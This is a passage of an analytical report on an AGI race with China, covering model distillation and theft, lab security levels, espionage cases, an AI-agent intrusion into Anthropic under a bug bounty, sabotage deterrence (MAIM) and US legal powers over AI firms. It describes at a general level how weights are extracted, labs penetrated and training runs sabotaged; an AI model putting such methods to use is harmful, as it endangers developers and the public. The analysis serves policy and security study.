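Aschenbrenner predicted that American companies would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and the public evidence of Chinese copying is mostly about chips and distillation. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because a successful theft can stay hidden for a long time. American codebreakers identified Hall as a spy soon after the war, but the government never prosecuted him because a trial would have revealed that it was reading Soviet messages, and the public did not find out until 1995.

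#### Distillation

A rival that trains its model on another model's answers gains most when those answers include the reasoning, because its model can then learn the steps as well as the result.

Distillation on the largest scale the House committee cites cannot replace the basic training of a large model. The committee's figure comes from Anthropic, which accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. At a thousand words per answer, that would be 16 billion words. DeepSeek trained V3 on nearly 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), about a thousand times as much.

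Distillation can do a lot for an existing model. In January 2025 DeepSeek greatly improved the reasoning of smaller open-weight models by training them on about 800,000 examples, mostly generated by its own R1 model. Anthropic reported about 20 times as many exchanges. So distillation could plausibly save a competent laboratory months of work on particular skills, while giving little help to a laboratory that couldn't train a good model itself.

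Companies try to block distillation by checking identities and closing suspicious accounts, but resellers make this difficult. According to the committee, one Chinese reseller, Chatfire, processes more than $1 million of usage a day and supplies over 70 smaller resellers. Many of the resellers' customers probably just want to use Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China, and distillers can hide among their traffic. The most reliable defence is to keep the model internal, so that rivals have to rely on theft or their own research.

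### How secure the companies are

The usual yardstick for protecting weights is a set of five security levels from a 2024 RAND report:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | The same states' highest-priority operations |

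At SL5, a defender must assume that more than a thousand specialists may work on the theft for years. AI Frontiers says they could hack the network, recruit employees, tamper with chips before delivery, and measure the building's power use and electromagnetic emissions for clues about the model, all at the same time. The defender would need computers with no outside connection, armed guards and a supply chain checked for hidden flaws. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, says that only the small groups working directly with the weights would have to follow the strictest rules.

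Releasing a model makes SL5 much harder to reach. Researchers have recovered part of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries, and Nevo said in 2025 that nobody had a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet while ensuring that attackers could not extract its weights. An internal model can stay off the internet, so a secret breakthrough could in principle be safer from theft than a released model, unless the company needs the secret model for everyday work on connected computers.

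Companies say little about how secure they are now. In 2024, according to *Situational Awareness*, Google DeepMind put itself at level 0 on its own scale, where level 4 gives some chance of stopping the most capable states. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop most attackers but not state programmes that specifically targeted the company, a standard roughly equivalent to SL3. The leading companies have probably improved since then, but SL5 needs defences that did not exist in 2025, and it is very unlikely that any company has reached it.

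A security expert whom Aschenbrenner consulted thought that even a private crash effort on security would not keep China out if stealing AGI weights were its top priority, and that only something like a government project could. Defense One (2026) reported that in July 2026 former officials urged US intelligence agencies to do more to protect AI companies from foreign spies. The expert and the officials both have a stake in the matter, but it is hard to see how a company could match an intelligence service on its own.

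### What the recent cases show

#### Allegations of copying

The House Select Committee on China concludes that China could not have a competitive AI industry without Western equipment, Western chips and "model capabilities stolen from American AI labs". This lumps together what China bought legally, what it smuggled and what it copied. The committee says it uses "steal" broadly, to include conduct that existing law does not clearly forbid.

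Its evidence on distillation comes largely from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which compete with the Chinese companies and would gain from restrictions on them. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek's R1 had "reasoning structures and phrase patterns" like those of its own models. That suggests distillation, but a model can also pick up such patterns from AI-written text on the internet. The counts of fraudulent accounts are stronger evidence, though only Anthropic can see the records behind them.

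Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University replied in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* (Xiao, 2026) that distillation is widely used, that its legal status is uncertain, and that American companies have used similar methods on one another. Xiao thinks Washington has turned an intellectual property question into a national security one. The reply is a fair objection to calling all distillation theft, but it doesn't address the fraudulent accounts, which would break Anthropic's rules even if distillation were legal.

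None of this settles how much Chinese companies gained. Their engineers are among the best in the world, as the committee itself says, and have had to learn to train good models with fewer chips.

#### A conviction and an arrest

In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer on 14 counts of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, the first American conviction for economic espionage involving AI. The engineer had taken more than 1,000 files about Google's AI computing systems while secretly serving as chief technology officer of a startup in China. The charges did not involve model weights. A rival could use such files to run its own chips more efficiently, much as the Soviets used the designs of American uranium plants.

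On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen, on 9 October. The company said it had seen no sign that the engineer had taken weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

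Prosecutors have not explained what the recordings were for. They say the engineer was often in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried to recruit him to a new AI venture, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026). They also say a Saudi military official booked flights out of the country for the engineer's wife and son after the arrest. The defence says the family had planned to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia, and that the official is a relative by marriage. The engineer, who has not been charged with spying for a government, pleaded not guilty in November to a single charge of intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026).

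Whatever the motive, the device was in a room where executives discuss unreleased research and plans. A microphone cannot copy weights, but someone listening could learn how far ahead OpenAI thought it was, which is what outsiders find hardest to judge. If the Saudi connection proves relevant, it would also show that China is not the only country with a reason to listen.

#### The intrusion at Anthropic

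In October 2026 Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools, told Anthropic that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme. It had spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success, then got in through flaws in other companies' business software. It reached meeting notes, salary details and internal chats about advanced AI models.

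Anthropic said Cathedral had not touched any weights, AI system code or customers' conversations with Claude. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and breaking the programme's rules, and Cathedral replied that it had looked at as little data as possible. Each company has a commercial interest in its own version. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the *Washington Post*, thought that the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

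If Anthropic's account is right, the defences around its weights held. But employees' chats about advanced models are likely to contain algorithmic secrets, or at least hints about which experiments worked. The intrusion suggests that a company can guard its model's weights well and still leave knowledge of how to build the next model exposed in ordinary office software. A state could also send agents like Cathedral's into many companies at once, and it would not report what it found.

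### China's response to Mythos

Anthropic gave Mythos to selected American companies and to the American and British governments, and kept it from China. Chinese officials resented this and feared that the United States would use the model for cyberattacks, according to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. They were drafting possible countermeasures, including sanctions on American AI companies, in case Washington acted first. Such sanctions would have done little to Anthropic, which does not operate in China.

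Some Chinese analysts saw the refusal as a reason for self-reliance. Li Yan, of a Beijing international relations institute, wrote in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026) that Anthropic had created "an exclusive AI club", and that exclusion from advanced models and computing power would gravely threaten China's security. Anthropic had restricted access to prevent misuse of Mythos, but the decision looked to Li like an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

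In June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, and some people claimed that it matched Mythos on certain security tasks. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* makes a better-supported comparison, between GLM-5.2's ability to work as an agent and that of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, a weaker model than Mythos. A co-founder of Z.ai said the same month that China would have a model as good as Mythos before the end of the year, which suggests that the company did not think GLM-5.2 was that good. Kimi K3 came closer in July, but the British and American testers found that it still trailed the best American models at cyberattacks.

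Beijing then faced a problem similar to Anthropic's. Officials from the Commerce Ministry reportedly met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) explains that if a Chinese company published the weights of a model like Mythos, anyone could use it to attack China, but restrictions would hurt an industry that has won foreign customers with cheap, open models. Chinese regulators had no standard way to block a model before its release. Whatever came of the talks, Moonshot was still able to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

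A Chinese company could already have a better model that it has not released. Stamos told Axios that it would be "arrogant and foolish" for Americans to assume otherwise. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, four writers on Chinese technology estimated the chance that Beijing would keep its first Mythos-level model inside the government and the laboratory. Three said 10%, 15% and 20%, and Irene Zhang said 45%. Zhang points out that China hid its early nuclear and missile programmes and built secret industrial cities under Mao. A model would be easier to hide than a city, though the few well-known researchers who built it might not be.

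So far the response looks much more like an industry carrying on quickly while officials work out what to do than like Stalin's response to Hiroshima. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress a few days after Anthropic announced Mythos that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI. If that is still true, they may see little need for a crash programme. But Soviet leaders also paid too little attention to reports of the American bomb until they saw what it could do.

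### Whether theft makes a race more dangerous

The main argument against theft is that it shrinks the lead a developer could use to take precautions. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one or two years leaves reasonable time for safety work, while one or two months leaves none.

Armstrong and colleagues' model gives a rough idea of how theft can raise the risk of disaster. Suppose both teams know each other's capabilities, each considers the other's success as bad as a disaster, and the leader is ahead by 0.6 in capability. The leader can choose a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% risk of disaster. If the follower steals enough to halve the gap, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.3 to stay ahead, and the risk rises to 70%.

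Keeping the theft secret does not lower the risk. A leader that doesn't know about the theft stays at 0.6, so the follower can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below 0.3. The risk is again about 70%, but the thief, rather than the victim, builds the dangerous AI.

These figures depend on the leader using its advantage for safety and on the better-placed team always winning. If luck matters more, a smaller lead does less harm. Theft could reduce the danger when a hostile follower is so far behind that recklessness is its only chance of winning. But a follower that has just stolen a powerful model may have skipped the research needed to control it.

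Hall defended his spying on different grounds. In 1944 he thought the Soviet Union needed to know about the bomb so that nobody could blackmail it, and in 1995 he suggested that an American monopoly might have led to a nuclear attack on China. Nobody can test that suggestion, but there is some evidence that the Soviet bomb made the Korean War more likely. In 1948 Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South. He agreed in 1950, partly because he believed his own bomb would deter the Americans. He had other reasons too, including the communist victory in China, but if spies brought the Soviet bomb forward by two years, they may have brought the war forward as well.

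Spying can also correct a false fear, such as the Allies' fear of a German bomb or the American belief in a missile gap. A spy in an AI company might report that the company had no secret breakthrough, and a government that believed this would have less reason to rush. Quick news about a rival can also make pacing easier, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

This is an argument for finding out how far a rival has got, which does not require copying its methods or weights. Satellites could count Soviet missiles without revealing how to build them. In an AI company, it is harder to learn about progress without also learning methods, because a microphone in a conference room or access to the office chat can reveal a method along with the news that it works. The target cannot tell which the spy wanted. When May's spying came to light in 1946, it probably made the Americans less willing to put atomic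 weapons under international control.

Theft of weights close to AGI therefore looks clearly dangerous, while undetected spying that only reveals a rival's progress could make a race safer. But a government that expects to be able to steal a breakthrough has less reason to destroy it, so if the leader's security were perfect, a frightened rival might have fewer options short of an attack.

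## When a rival might sabotage or attack

A government that cannot catch up with the leader in AI may try to stop it. It could secretly spoil a training run so that the model comes out worse than expected, or openly bomb data centres. Fighting harms both sides, so there should be a deal that both would prefer to fighting, and political scientists have explained why states sometimes fail to reach one.

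### Why a coming shift in power can cause war

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) emphasizes two reasons why rational states go to war instead of reaching a settlement. One is private information. Each side knows its own strength and has a motive to exaggerate it, so they may never find terms both accept. The other is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it and cannot credibly promise not to.

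A commitment problem can cause war even if both sides know everything. In an invented example, states A and B share something worth 100 a year for two years. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on, and each side loses 10 in the war. A would have an 80% chance of winning a war this year but only a 20% chance next year, because B is about to acquire a new technology.

If A attacks now, it can expect 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150, and B can expect 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30. Peace would leave 200 to share, so both could do better. For example, A could take all 100 this year and 60 next year, leaving 40 for B. But by next year B could expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 from a war, so it would not hand over more than 30. A can therefore get at most 100 + 30 = 130 from peace, which is less than 150, so it attacks. B would be willing to promise the 60, but A knows that B would have no reason to keep the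 promise.

If the technology cut A's chance of winning only to 50%, B would expect 40 from a war next year and would hand over up to 60. A could then get as much as 160 from peace, so the war would be avoidable. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) makes the general argument that bargaining breaks down when power shifts so far and so fast that the rising state cannot compensate the declining one in time. A lead in AI that grew over 20 years would allow time for many small concessions, but recursive self-improvement might shift power too quickly for them.

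### When the project is hidden

In the example, A can see the technology coming. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro consider what happens when it cannot. They point out that most large, rapid gains in military power come from a decision to invest. If rivals can see the investment, they can threaten to attack unless it stops, and in the model this threat keeps the peace. If they cannot see it, a state may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal the result once it is too late to stop. Its rival knows this and may attack on suspicion alone, sometimes hitting a state that was not arming.

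In an illustrative example, a government values its present position at 100. It would lose 40 of that if a rival's secret AI project succeeded, and 10 if it launched an attack that was certain to stop the project. If the government thinks the project exists with probability p, its expected loss from waiting is 40p, so attacking has the smaller expected loss once p is above 25%. If an attack would only halve the loss from the project, it prevents an expected loss of 20p, and the threshold rises to 50%. A 5% risk of setting off a war that destroyed everything would add 5 to the expected loss from attacking and raise the thresholds to 37.5% and 75%.

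In the earlier example about silence, an observer's suspicion rose to 67% if the rival worked in an open field and to 11% if it worked in a secretive one. A suspicion of 67% would justify an attack in three of these four cases, while 11% would not justify one in any of them.

A government that attacks when it sees a 30% chance that a rival has a secret project will find no project seven times out of ten. Governments will act on weaker suspicion when an attack is more likely to work, so better weapons lead to more attacks on states that have no project. Debs and Monteiro reach the same conclusion in their model. Better tools for sabotaging data centres could therefore make mistaken attacks over AI more common.

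Their main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The American government suspected that Iraq was secretly rebuilding its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, and expected that a war would be cheap and certain to end the threat. After the attacks of September 2001, it was also less willing to tolerate this uncertainty. The invaders found no active nuclear programme. Saddam Hussein had abandoned Iraq's nuclear programme after the 1991 Gulf War but was reluctant to prove this, partly because he did not want to look weak to Iran.

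The model explains why a strong state might attack a weak one on poor evidence. It explains the last few months before the invasion less well. United Nations inspectors were back in Iraq by then and reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme, which should have lowered Washington's suspicion. The political scientist David Lake puts more of the blame on self-deception by both governments. If he is right, false alarms about AI are more likely than the model implies.

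### A proposal to deter a race by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of sabotage can create stability between rival states. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the AI data company Scale AI. They reason that a state that builds superintelligence endangers all the others, whether it keeps control of the system or loses it. They therefore expect other states to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance, and they argue that a government that foresees this will not start one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence.

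Their example of an escalation ladder has five rungs:

1. Spying on an AI company's messages, staff and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing model weights, degrading training runs or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including attacks on many data centres or threats to targets unrelated to AI.

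#### Seeing the project

Hendrycks and colleagues think spying on AI companies is easy, and that one unknown flaw in iPhones or the office chat program Slack would let spies into most of them. Jason Ross Arnold disagrees. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that reliable observation is harder than they admit. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also casts doubt on whether great powers would recognise the critical threshold before superintelligence arrived. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a government could watch a project closely and still misjudge how dangerous the AI was.

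*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to let others look inside their projects. MAIM probably did not create the problem. But a threat deters only people who expect to be caught, and a new method running in data centres that everyone already knows about is very hard to detect. Debs and Monteiro's model predicts trouble in this situation.

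#### Agreeing on the red line

Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but AI advances gradually. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a developer could move forward in steps too small for any one to justify retaliation. *Refining MAIM*, a critique by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also finds the red lines unclear and impossible to monitor.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state crosses a usable red line when a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation of AI with full autonomy. Abecassis objects that this might produce superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months to years in most projections. They also argue that a red line can be vague and still work. American generals have suggested that a bad enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without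 saying how bad, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid.

The proposed line between "mostly automated" and "fully automated" is clear in theory, but companies seem to be approaching it gradually. Even with access to Anthropic, METR could not tell whether the company's pace had barely changed or nearly tripled. A foreign intelligence agency would have to judge from outside when a company had crossed the line.

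#### Being able to stop it

Hendrycks and colleagues say that no defence can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. They also think covert sabotage is easy to disguise, because training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes.

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, an early response from RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that the threat was credible. Mazarr restates the argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also questioned whether even a credible threat would deter a government, because giving up its project would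 lose it just as surely as sabotage would, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some states might race despite threats, but argue that the threats would still slow them by making them spend money on protection instead of research, and could steer them away from the riskiest methods. They also suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

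Data centres are vulnerable to attack. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But bombing chips does not destroy an algorithmic secret, and a developer that knows the method can continue in any data centres it has left. An attack after a secret breakthrough would therefore be more likely to delay the danger than to end it, so the higher threshold in the illustration is more realistic.

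#### Controlling escalation

Both sides would have to know the escalation ladder in advance, so that neither mistook a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues also want data centres built far from cities, to keep civilians out of the way if someone attacks one.

Wildeford and Delaney reply that the threat of retaliation could deter the sabotage itself. They cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja use essentially the same policy to show that vague threats work, but here it counts against them. If fear of nuclear retaliation stops China from attacking the American power grid, it would probably also stop China from openly attacking the power plants that supply an American AI project.

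Covert sabotage avoids this problem, but its secrecy makes it hard to warn the rival. Hendrycks and Khoja say that early acts of sabotage can show a rival that it has crossed a line. A rival that thinks its training run failed through bad luck won't get that message. If the sabotage is obvious, the attacker loses the protection of secrecy and has to worry about retaliation.

Rehman and colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other's projects almost paranoidly for a moment nobody could define. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state seeking dominance is the aggressor and the saboteur is defending itself. They expect opinion to shift as governments understand the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Despite its objections, MIRI agrees that states cannot be expected to do nothing. MAIM is more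 convincing as a forecast of spying and quiet sabotage than as a way to keep the peace.

### Whether a race would provoke an attack

Katzke and Futerman argue that the danger of attack is a reason not to race at all. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. *The Manhattan Trap* accepts both assumptions and concludes that a rival would see the American project as a threat to its survival and might attack before the project was finished. A limited attack, perhaps only on data centres and chip factories, could look less dangerous to the rival than waiting.

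They argue that the United States could escape this danger in only three ways. It might keep its progress secret, which they think is very unlikely. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. Or its rivals might hold back because they thought they could win, but the race would then have to be so close that nobody had time for safety work. Good security doesn't help either, because rivals that can't keep up by stealing the research have more reason to attack.

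They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each side gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A state therefore does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too. If racing is less dangerous, the choice can become the prisoner's dilemma in RAND's model, where each side races whatever the other does.

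The argument seems to follow from its assumptions, but those assumptions may be wrong. American companies race one another for profit whatever China does, so there can be a race even if Beijing sees no threat. If the breakthrough is a new method, the second escape is also more plausible than Katzke and Futerman allow.

#### Whether AGI would defeat nuclear deterrence

Fearon, whose 1995 article set out the commitment problem, disputes the assumption that AGI would give a state a decisive advantage. He argues that to escape nuclear retaliation, a state with AGI would have to destroy all its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or build a nearly perfect defence against them. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

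A disarming strike would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden bomb at the same moment. Nobody can rehearse such an attack, so thousands of steps would have to go right the first time, and an AI could not reliably estimate the chances of success. The defender could add decoys, choose routes at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, since an enemy could smuggle small nuclear devices into the country along drug-trafficking routes.

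If Fearon is right, a rival's AGI would be a serious problem but not one worth a war. In the illustration above, suppose the loss from a rival's success were 8 instead of 40. An attack that brings a loss of 10 would then never be worthwhile, even if the attacker were certain the project existed. The argument covers only states with well-protected nuclear weapons, so it is less comforting for Taiwan than for China. Fearon also accepts that AGI could weaken existing nuclear forces for a while and set off a costly and dangerous effort to restore them.

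Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the same collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe. A government could start a war because it believed its rival was about to carry out a disarming strike, even if such a strike was technically impossible. Mueller also points out that China might not want to attack. It could let the Americans reach AGI first, steal or copy what it needed, and try to use the technology better.

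Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* sets out the conditions that make preventive attacks more or less likely. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, finds that the overall probability of war is low and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. A country with a secret breakthrough may therefore be an attacker as well as a target.

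### What states did when a rival was building the bomb

The United States was in that position between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had atomic bombs. Some Americans argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it could build its own. Hendrycks and colleagues note that even Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher better known as a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes. However, he mainly wanted to threaten war to make Moscow accept international control of atomic weapons.

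Washington did not attack, although officials expected Moscow to build a bomb eventually. They thought that was still years away, and they doubted that a war would succeed. In May 1949 an American military committee estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40% without forcing a surrender. The Red Army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. President Truman publicly rejected preventive war in 1950, and the Air Force suspended a general who had advocated it.

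American officials also considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They sounded out Moscow about joint action in 1963, without success, and in 1964 decided not to attack alone. A State Department study had argued that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power much less than people feared. Fearon now makes roughly the same argument about AGI. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

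In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel feared Iraq would use to make plutonium. Iraq then began a larger, secret programme based on enriching uranium, which is easier to hide than a reactor. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concludes that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower technical route but also prompted a determined weapons effort that had not existed before. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after the 1991 war. An attack on large AI data centres could similarly push a developer towards smaller, scattered sites and methods that need fewer chips.

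Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, is the closest precedent for covert sabotage under MAIM. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It made uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin at damaging speeds while showing the operators normal readings. Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges, and estimates of the delay range from almost nothing to about two years. Stuxnet did not start a war, but it also did not end the dispute over Iran's nuclear program, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

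The states attacked in these cases had no nuclear weapons to strike back with. The Soviet Union had none before 1949 either, but it had an army that could take Europe. China, Russia and the United States can all retaliate today, so an open attack by one of them on another's data centres seems unlikely unless the attacker believes its survival is at stake. Covert sabotage is much more plausible, and successful cases may never have become public.

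### How a leader could make an attack less likely

Mueller describes three ways a leader can discourage an attack. It can protect its AI industry by hiding, hardening or duplicating the important parts, so that an attack would achieve little. It can threaten to retaliate. Or it can reassure its rivals, for example by sharing technology or letting them see more of its work, so that they have less to fear from leaving it alone.

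Each approach has a weakness. Protection is expensive, and an attacker can look for whatever the defender has missed. It is hard to threaten retaliation for sabotage that nobody can trace. A threat to hit the rival's AI industry in return may not deter a country that is losing the race and would gladly lose its own data centres if the leader lost its data centres too. Reassurance depends on reputation, which changes slowly.

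The approaches can also undermine one another. MAIM requires each side's AI projects to remain vulnerable, so Hendrycks and colleagues advise against hardening them, while a government that wants to deter attacks would harden them. The advice on location conflicts too. Putting data centres in remote places puts fewer civilians at risk, but Mueller observes that placing likely targets near civilians can make retaliation more believable, so a remote site can be a more tempting target.

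Mazarr favours protection and reassurance over threats. Under this approach, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would keep up in research and make its AI industry and infrastructure hard to cripple. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly through many small steps, with no single moment at which one country could seize control. If that is wrong and power shifts suddenly, a promise not to attack would face the same commitment problem as any other bargain. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience, but does not rely on a particular path to AGI.

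A leader with a secret breakthrough can make itself more resilient to attack without revealing anything. Spare data centres and better protection against hackers reduce what an attacker can gain, and give the leader little extra ability to attack anyone else. But companies own most of the American AI industry and may resist paying for spare capacity that brings in no revenue.

Mueller also advises a leader not to exaggerate what AGI could do in war. Governments have limited influence over such claims, since companies can attract investment by promising a technology that changes everything. As an example, Katzke and Futerman cite Amodei's 2024 call for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Chinese officials could reasonably take that as a statement of intent.

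## How a home government takes control of a breakthrough

A government can use the law to take control of a breakthrough made in its own country, but only if it knows the breakthrough exists, and the United States government might not. Harris and Harris (2025) point out in *America's Superintelligence Project* that Chinese intelligence agencies spy on American companies while American agencies do not, so Beijing may at times know more about OpenAI's latest advances than Washington does. Much of their evidence comes from anonymous interviews, so outsiders cannot check their claim that Chinese spies have almost certainly got into every leading American laboratory. But American agencies do face legal limits on spying on American companies, so officials might hear of a breakthrough only when the company chose to mention it.

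### The degrees of control

| Degree of control | Main legal basis in the United States | Where it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Briefings and tests | Voluntary agreements, or the Defense Production Act's power to demand information | Officials have to know what to ask |
| Security requirements | Terms of government contracts | They bind only companies that want the contracts |
| Secrecy orders | Invention Secrecy Act, or the Atomic Energy Act for nuclear information | Patent applications and nuclear matters only |
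| Priority contracts | Defense Production Act | May not force a company to change its product |
| Export licences | Export Control Reform Act | Published information is exempt |
| Shareholdings | Purchase, or a bargain over subsidies | The company has to agree |
| A merged national project | Contracts and money from Congress | Probably needs a new law if companies resist |
| Full ownership | A new law | The government must pay a fair price |

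#### Secrecy

The United States has no general power to declare a private discovery secret. The ordinary classification system covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it leaves out a training method that a company found with its own money.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, officials can forbid a private inventor to disclose an invention, but only after the inventor applies for a patent. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) counted 5,792 of these secrecy orders in force, and 43 of that year's new orders applied to people who had no government job or contract. The federation calls such orders constitutionally suspect because they restrict a private citizen's speech before it occurs. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (2026), a law article, raises the same doubt. The bigger limitation for AI is that a company that wants to hide a method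 won't apply for a patent on it.

#### Priority contracts

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law from 1950, is probably the strongest tool a president already has. Title I of the Act lets the president make companies fill defence orders before other orders, as the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* explains. President Biden used the Act in a 2023 executive order to make AI developers report their safety tests and large computing clusters, but President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

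It is much less clear whether the Defense Production Act can make a company change its product. The Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026 but, according to Lawfare, apparently dropped the threat by the end of that week, so no court had to decide. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, argued that the answer depends on what the government demands, and that the law's ambiguities help both sides. An expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* said that no government had used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe. A secret breakthrough would add another difficulty, because the Commerce Department's rules let a company refuse an order for an item it does not supply, and a developer could argue that it does not supply a model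 it has never sold.

Controlling chips might work better. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that a president could use the Act to steer computing power to a government project, which might leave too little for anyone else to train a leading model. The companies would still belong to their shareholders but could no longer compete. Whether a president could do this without Congress or the courts is disputed.

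The Act's future was also in doubt in 2026. Most of its powers were due to expire on 30 September, and the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill that would extend them for five years but set conditions on the use of Title I. On 8 October the administration announced up to $150 million for oil refineries under the Act, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). That funding came under a different title, so it does not show that the power to give companies orders is still in force. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy.

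#### Export licences

Export controls can restrict who works on a breakthrough inside a company, as well as where the company sends it. The US Commerce Department can require a licence to send a listed technology abroad. Sharing that technology with a foreign employee in the United States also counts as an export to that person's country, unless the employee is a permanent resident. If the department listed a training method, a company might have to get licences for some of its researchers or keep them off the work.

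Published information is exempt from export controls, so the law would do little about a model whose weights are already on the internet. It is less clear whether a foreigner who only uses a model on an American server has received an export. The Commerce Department had long treated using software remotely as different from exporting it, so its June 2026 order cutting foreigners off from Anthropic's two newest models was a significant step.

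#### Shares and seizure

The US government can buy part of a company by agreement, as it did in 2025 when it took 10% of the chipmaker Intel. Taking a company against its owners' will is much harder. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to head off a strike. Two months later the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so without authorisation from Congress. The original Defense Production Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A president who wanted to nationalise an AI company today would almost certainly need a new law.

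### How the United States took over atomic research

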